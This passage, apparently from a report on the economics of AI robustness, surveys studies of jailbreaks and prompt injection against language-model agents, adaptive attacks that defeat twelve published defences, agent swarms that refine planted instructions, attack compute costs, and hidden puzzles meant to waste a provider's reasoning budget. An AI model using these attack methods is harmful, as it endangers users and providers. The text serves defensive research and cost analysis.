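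In experiments with 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help, all ten monitoring rules either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. More computing power cannot help here, since the proof holds even for a defender with an unlimited amount. A provider would need other information or controls, such as reliable identity checks or a charge for opening new accounts.

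Monitoring should work better against attacks that need many queries. The AI Security Institute's automated attack sent more than 600,000 queries to each system, and most of the early ones triggered the classifier. The institute ran it from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. On ordinary accounts, repeated alarms would probably have led to a ban, so the institute recommends watching for suspicious patterns across traffic instead of judging each exchange alone. An attacker could spread the alarms across many accounts, but would have to open and pay for them.

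### One repair, and one failure, for every user

A central provider can repair a weakness for all users at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case that also shows the main risk of central operation. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

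After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model on June 12. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Access resumed on July 1, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

The repair took less than three weeks and covered every user, but the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and a less capable model answers those instead. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, and in Go, KataGo's defences against known attacks repeatedly failed against new versions of those attacks. A provider can correct an overcautious safeguard in the same way, as Anthropic did when it later retrained Fable 5's biology classifier so that it blocks far fewer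 harmless questions.

The weakness seems to have been minor, since Anthropic's tests showed that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Yet one report and one government order were enough to shut down the service for every user worldwide for 19 days, including people who had nothing to do with software security. If the model had been running on users' own devices, nobody could have switched it off, but repairing it would have taken longer.

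### Models on phones and cameras

Phones and cameras have limited memory and power, so developers often compress the models that run on them by removing weights (pruning) or storing weights less precisely (quantisation). Compression by itself seems to have little effect on robustness. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested networks that interpret brain signals, and one had 22% to 24% accuracy under attack whether it was left at full precision, pruned by half or quantised. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) also found little effect in adversarially trained networks, though it cites earlier studies in which heavy pruning made networks easier to attack. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) reports that, with suitable training, compressed networks can keep a certified guarantee of robustness.

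A device can also benefit from a data centre's training compute. Adversarial training adds no computation per query, so a developer can train a robust network centrally and then install it on millions of phones. But the device cannot run a very large network, or apply a computation-heavy defence to every query.

Defences that need little computing power work poorly on the device. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of cleaning pictures before classification. Earlier studies had mostly used larger networks, while this one included the compact designs common in cameras and phones. Cleaning did not reliably restore the right answer for attacked pictures, often leaving the wrong one in place, and it often changed the network's answer for unaltered pictures.

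Mukta and colleagues suggest using this difference to detect attacks, treating a picture as more suspicious if cleaning does not change the answer. The check needs no retraining, but an attacker who knows about it could look for pictures whose answers do change. In *GateDrain*, cleaning also seemed to help until the attacker took it into account.

Large purifiers in data centres also lose much of their apparent robustness under adaptive attack, so their failure on devices is partly a weakness of the method. Devices are more specifically at a disadvantage because their owners can copy the weights, test attacks unnoticed and delay updates. Running a model on many devices does not avoid a shared flaw either, because if every phone has the same network, a picture that fools one will generally fool them all.

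### Independent parties with different models

Independent parties can avoid a shared flaw if their models really differ. Andreina and colleagues tested this with groups of three, five or seven image classifiers, combining the answers within each group. Each party trained its classifier on its own part of the data, whereas the members of an ordinary ensemble usually train on the same data. Each party could also choose its own network design and training method.

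Their explanation uses the gradients of the attacker's model and the target. If the attacker makes a small change of size ε in the direction that most increases the loss of their own model, the target's loss rises by about

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta$$

Here $\|g\|$ is the size of the target's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the gradients point the same way, the attack works as well as one with full access to the target. At an angle of 60 degrees it has half the effect, and at 90 degrees almost none. Training models in different ways tends to increase the angle.

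Andreina and colleagues report that this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to about 40% against a leading transfer attack. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by at most 1.1% to 13.5%, depending on the set-up. A loss near the top of that range would be hard for most services to accept. It probably arises because each party has only part of the data.

The study covered only transfer attacks. Its formula suggests that the group has no protection against an attacker who has every member's weights, because that attacker can follow the combined gradient directly. An attacker who can query the whole group could also adapt the attack to its answers. One company could train equally varied models, so the benefit does not strictly require independent owners. Separate ownership mainly keeps one company's mistake, or one order to shut down, from stopping every member.

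Whether such variety makes people safer depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose five providers run separate systems, each with an independent 10% chance of a serious weakness. The chance that all five have one is 0.001%, so a hospital that can switch between them is much safer than one that depends on a single provider. But someone who wants help with a weapon needs just one weak system, and the chance that at least one of the five is weak is 41%. FAR.AI's results fit the second case, since an attacker who couldn't get help from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could have used Grok 4.5 instead.

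## What happens when the attacker also spends more?

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and no attempt affects another, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts. A defence that cuts the success rate to 0.1% raises this to 693 attempts. A program that makes one attempt a second takes about 12 minutes to make that many, instead of about one.

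Real attempts do not follow the formula exactly, partly because some requests are harder than others. Suppose half of an attacker's requests succeed on 10% of attempts and the other half on 0.1%. The average is about 5%, so the formula predicts that 99% of requests will have succeeded after 100 attempts each. But while nearly all of the easy requests would have succeeded by then, less than a tenth of the hard ones would have, making the overall success rate 55%.

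Extra attempts can also help an attacker less when they are too similar. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested planted instructions on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the best kind worked about half the time. At least one of ten varied attempts would almost certainly succeed, but with ten copies of the same prompt the chance falls to 93.6% (interval 82% to 99%). An attacker who studies each failure, however, can make the next attempt better than the last.

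### Success rates over many attempts

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows how far these effects can move results from the formula's predictions. Its attacker planted instructions for seven web-browsing AI agents, on 1,024 tasks each. It began with a fixed injection and revised it after each failure, for up to 64 attempts in total. The third column below applies the formula to the first attempt's success rate.

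| Agent's model | First attempt | Formula, 64 attempts | Measured, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 32% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 73% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 85% | 93% |

First attempts at an attack succeeded about a quarter as often against GPT-5.5 as against Sonnet 5, but once the attacker could revise, attacks succeeded on twice as many tasks against GPT-5.5. Single-attempt success rates are therefore a poor guide to which model will better resist repeated attacks. Attacks were harder when they had to change something in an application than when they only had to change the agent's answer. Against Sonnet 5, they succeeded on 8% of the application tasks and 41% of the answer tasks. Against GPT-5.5, the rates were 29% and 81%.

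The agents' weaknesses also overlapped. The attacker beat Sonnet 5 on 314 tasks, and on 284 of these it also beat all six other agents, although it developed its attacks on each agent separately.

In September, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 as a coding agent, giving an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. An extra check for planted instructions cut the share of successful attempts from 9.3% to 2.05%. If each attempt independently had a 2.05% chance of success, the attacker would be expected to succeed at least once in about 39 of the 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 18, down from 31 without the check, so the check seems to have blocked nearly all attacks in some scenarios. Anthropic's other safeguards pass some coding requests to an older model, which may also make success rates differ between scenarios.

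An earlier Claude model shows a similar curve. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, success would have been almost certain within 30 attempts.

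For much longer runs of attempts, researchers have studied an attack that makes random changes to a harmful request and sends each version. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed results for 159 requests sent to several leading models of 2024. Each single request followed the formula. The average over all requests rose much more slowly, roughly as

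$$-\ln(\text{average success rate}) \approx a\,n^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. Once most requests have succeeded, the left side is close to the share that still fails. If $b$ were 0.3, ten times as many attempts would halve that share. For a single request, by contrast, ten times as many attempts would cut a 50% chance of failure to 0.1%. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the slower curve appears only when enough requests have success rates close to zero. One Llama model had no such requests, and attacks on it succeeded faster than the curve predicts.

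Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, made up to 10,000 attempts per request against small open models and found that $b$ grows with the number of attempts. A curve fitted to a short test would therefore underestimate an attacker who makes many more attempts. How much requests differ in difficulty also depends on the model. By Biroli's fitted figures, a request two standard deviations harder than typical needs about 3 times as many attempts as a typical one on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and about 34 times as many on a related model with 7 billion. These results cover only random changes, so an attacker who learns from earlier attempts could do better.

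Long runs also magnify scoring mistakes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent the same harmful requests 100 times. The success rate was 100% when they counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, 50% when a language model judged the responses, and about 42% in an informal manual check. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses as harmful would produce a 63% success rate after 100 attempts, even if the model never gave a harmful response.

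A provider can also limit an attacker's attempts by banning accounts. Without bans, a lower success rate only delays a persistent attacker. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of triggering a ban. An attacker with a 1% success rate then has a 17% chance of succeeding before the ban, and needs about 6 accounts on average. With a 0.1% success rate, the chance falls to 2% and the average rises to about 51 accounts.

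### Twelve defences against determined attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences for language models against attackers who adapted to each one and had ample computing power. Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some use separate detectors, and two rely on a secret the attacker supposedly does not know. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

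The researchers used whichever attack seemed most promising against each defence. Sometimes they followed gradients, and sometimes they trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success. They also ran a search in which a language model rewrote the best earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Attack success rose above 90% for most of the defences. Against one that trains the model to resist prompt injection, it rose from 2% to 96%.

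The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how much more work the search needed against some of the defences. The median in the table excludes scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Repeats the user's request at the end | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
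| Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| Google's detector, Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard, another detector | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Running the model twice as a defence roughly doubles the computation for every query, but it raised the median number of attempts an attacker needed only from 13 to 20. PIGuard did best, but the agent it protected completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as it did without the defence. Both defences would have appeared perfect if they had been tested only on a fixed set of known attacks.

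People were still better attackers than the search program. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69%. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. The group had an advantage because many people worked on each scenario independently, whereas the program ran once. The program usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr and colleagues expect that running several separate searches would help more than running one search for longer.

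Image purifiers also lost much of their apparent robustness under adaptive attack. The study is strong evidence against trusting fixed tests. It is weaker evidence about what a much larger detector could do, because most of the twelve defences use little computing power and the detectors were mostly small models.

### Attackers with better models

By late 2026, an attacker could also buy more capable help from AI agents. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used 16 agents working in eight teams. The agents proposed instructions to plant, saw how the target responded, and shared notes and their best attempts. Together they could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The goal was always to make the target call an unrelated tool, usually a harmless one, such as a tool that logs a health reading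 during a request to book a tutor.

The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The first three columns of results are for 150 attempts, and the last is for all 320.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
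| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |

Against Gemini 4 Argon, the weaker attackers failed in all 150 attempts, but a copy of the same model succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios, and in 34 with the full budget. If the attempts had been independent, the larger budget would have raised the success rate only to about 26%. The agents may have learned as they went, though with this number of scenarios part of the difference could be chance. Judging by the agents' records, Argon may have succeeded as an attacker partly because it checked the shared results more often and moved to promising approaches sooner.

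Targets have also improved. The strongest attacker beat Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90 scenarios but the newer Argon in only 34. Both results fit Panfilov and colleagues' finding that success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target. Kurakin and colleagues tested the Gemini models without Google's additional defences. Models may also resist harmful instructions better than harmless ones.

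Better attackers can also combine more tricks. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a defender with fixed capacity falls behind as the number of possible combinations grows. Twenty ways to disguise a request give 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. The paper's simplest result assumes that protection against one combination does nothing against any other. This assumption is too pessimistic, since models trained on one attack often resist similar ones. Combining many disguises can also make the answer less useful to the attacker.

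### Is a more expensive attack a safer system?

Nasr and colleagues count the computing power an attack needs as protection only if it is on the scale needed to break encryption, which is far more than a day on a cluster of chips. A 128-bit encryption key has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to get through them all. Each further bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the user's. Adversarial training of language models has not given defenders this advantage, since Howe and colleagues found that attackers could keep up while increasing their compute more slowly than the defender.

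By comparison, renting a hundred graphics chips for a day costs $4,800, assuming $2 an hour per chip. Prices fall, and an attacker may need to pay only once.

By contrast, *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a provider should try to make attacks too expensive for the people likely to attempt them, because real attackers have limited budgets and choose attacks that are worth the effort. By this reasoning, an attack cost of $4,800 is useful protection against someone who hopes to steal $50, but not against someone after a company's secrets. Both positions can be right, because Nasr and colleagues ask whether a defence works at all, while Ehghaghi and colleagues ask whom it would stop.

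To measure the expense, Ehghaghi and colleagues count the FLOPs an attack uses, including those of any model that helps to write or judge the attempts. They then plot the success rate against this total instead of the number of attempts. One summary figure is the compute needed to succeed on half of a set of 200 harmful requests. They calculated it for three sizes of Qwen2.5, allowing up to ten steps per request:

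| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack (GCG) | 20.0 trillion FLOPs | 173.7 trillion | 399.7 trillion | 20× |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 15.5 trillion | 33.9 trillion | 38.9 trillion | 2.5× |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 trillion | 13.4 trillion | 22.8 trillion | 2.8× |

Most of the twentyfold increase comes from the size of the target. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each run takes about 15 times as much computation. The remaining factor of about 1.3 (20 ÷ 15) comes from the attacker needing more steps. The provider also needs about 15 times as much computation to answer each ordinary query with the larger model, so only the factor of 1.3 increases the attack's computation relative to the service's. That factor is a rough estimate because the attacks succeeded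 within very few steps.

The same division does not work for the template attack, because its total includes a judge model that stays the same size whatever the target. The total would therefore rise less than fifteenfold even if the number of attempts stayed constant. The template attack's success rate after ten attempts fell from 99% to 94%, which suggests that the larger model resisted templates only slightly better. The gradient attack's success rate fell from 99% to 73%.

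Even the expensive attack was affordable. Running the gradient attack on all 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card, or one to three minutes per request. At an assumed $1 an hour, each request cost between 1.5 and 5 cents. The final price matters more than the multiple, because a twentyfold increase from a fraction of a cent deters few people.

Extra training did not always increase the compute needed for an attack. Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, went through three stages of training after pretraining. The template attack needed 52.4 trillion FLOPs after the first stage, 40.9 trillion after the second and 25.7 trillion after the third. A safety-trained version of Qwen3 took slightly more compute to attack with templates, but the gradient attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this happened because the safety training used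 attacks in ordinary language. The compute needed to attack that model also differed about fivefold between subjects, and help for cybercrime was among those that needed the least.

### Who pays, and how often

While the provider pays for an inference-time defence on every query, an attacker pays once to find an attack and can then use it again until the provider repairs the weakness. Anthropic gives the example of a malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which compromises every agent that reads it and follows the hidden instructions. If finding an attack costs $A$ and it works on $m$ victims, each worth $v$ to the attacker, the attack pays when

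$$v > \frac{A}{m}$$

leaving out the cost of delivering it.

This hypothetical example uses real prices. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose a provider charging those prices answers a million queries a day, each with 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. As a defence, it adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning to every answer, which cuts each attack attempt's chance of success from 1% to 0.1%. Suppose also that attempts are independent and the attacker pays the list price.

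| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one query | $0.08 | $0.16 |
| Average attempts to find an attack | 100 | 1,000 |
| Attacker's cost to find one | $8 | $160 |
| Attacker's cost per victim, 1,000 victims | $0.008 | $0.16 |
| Extra reasoning for all queries, per day | – | $80,000 |

The attacker's cost rises twentyfold, tenfold from the extra attempts and twofold from the more expensive queries. If each victim is worth $50, the defence stops an attacker who has to find a new attack for every victim, but not one who can reuse the same email a thousand times. To stop that attacker, the provider would have to detect and block the attack after three victims, which would raise the cost per victim to about $53.

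The $80,000 overstates the provider's own expense, because list prices normally include a profit. The provider could also have the model reason longer on only the 1% of queries that look most suspicious. That would reduce the figure to $800, but attacks that looked innocent would get no extra reasoning.

Attackers can cut their costs further by developing an attack on a cheaper model and then using it on their target. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed gradient attacks on one open model and used them on Qwen3-8B, where they succeeded on 15% of requests. Using more computation on the first model did not raise that rate by much. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which model the attacks were developed on, so the size of the saving is unclear. Anthropic also reports that browser attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.7 still worked on newer models when those models had no additional safeguards.

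Attackers can reuse the idea behind an attack even when they can't reuse its exact text. In one experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with an empty list of strategies and succeeded in 65% of scenarios. When the attacking agents could add each successful strategy to the list and use it in later scenarios, they succeeded in 95%. The number of attempts allowed per scenario was the same, so the early successes made later ones easier.

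### Attacks on the provider's budget

An attacker may want to waste computing power instead of obtaining a forbidden answer. This kind of attack needs a defence or service that uses more computing power on some inputs than on others. An ensemble of five models does the same amount of work on every picture of a given size, so an attacker can only increase its work by sending more pictures. A reasoning model, by contrast, can use a hundred tokens on one question and many thousands on another. Staged screening has a similar weakness, because an attacker can make harmless inputs look suspicious enough to reach the stage that uses more computing power.

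Zaremba and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's early reasoning models could get stuck in unproductive loops. An attacker could try to trigger such loops by hiding a long puzzle in a web page that AI agents read. If the puzzle caused 20,000 extra tokens of reasoning, each reading would cost $0.80 at Fable 5.2's list price. 100,000 readings would cost $80,000, while the attacker would pay only for the page.

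The provider's pricing determines who bears that loss. A customer who pays by the token would pay for the wasted reasoning, while the provider would cover the cost on a free service or a fixed subscription. If attackers send the queries from their own accounts and pay by the token, they mostly waste their own money, though they may still slow the service for others.

This kind of attack could be hard to notice because the final answer may be correct. A guard classifier that screens for harmful content would have nothing to flag. The provider can watch for unusually long reasoning, but hard mathematical problems also produce long reasoning.

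Providers can contain the damage by limiting how long the model reasons. If the provider stopped the model after 4,000 extra tokens, each reading of the hypothetical page would cost at most $0.16. But the same limit would cut off honest users with difficult problems and weaken any protection that depends on longer reasoning. Providers that use longer reasoning as a defence therefore have to choose a limit high enough for the model to resist attacks on its answers, but low enough to restrict how much an attacker can make them spend.
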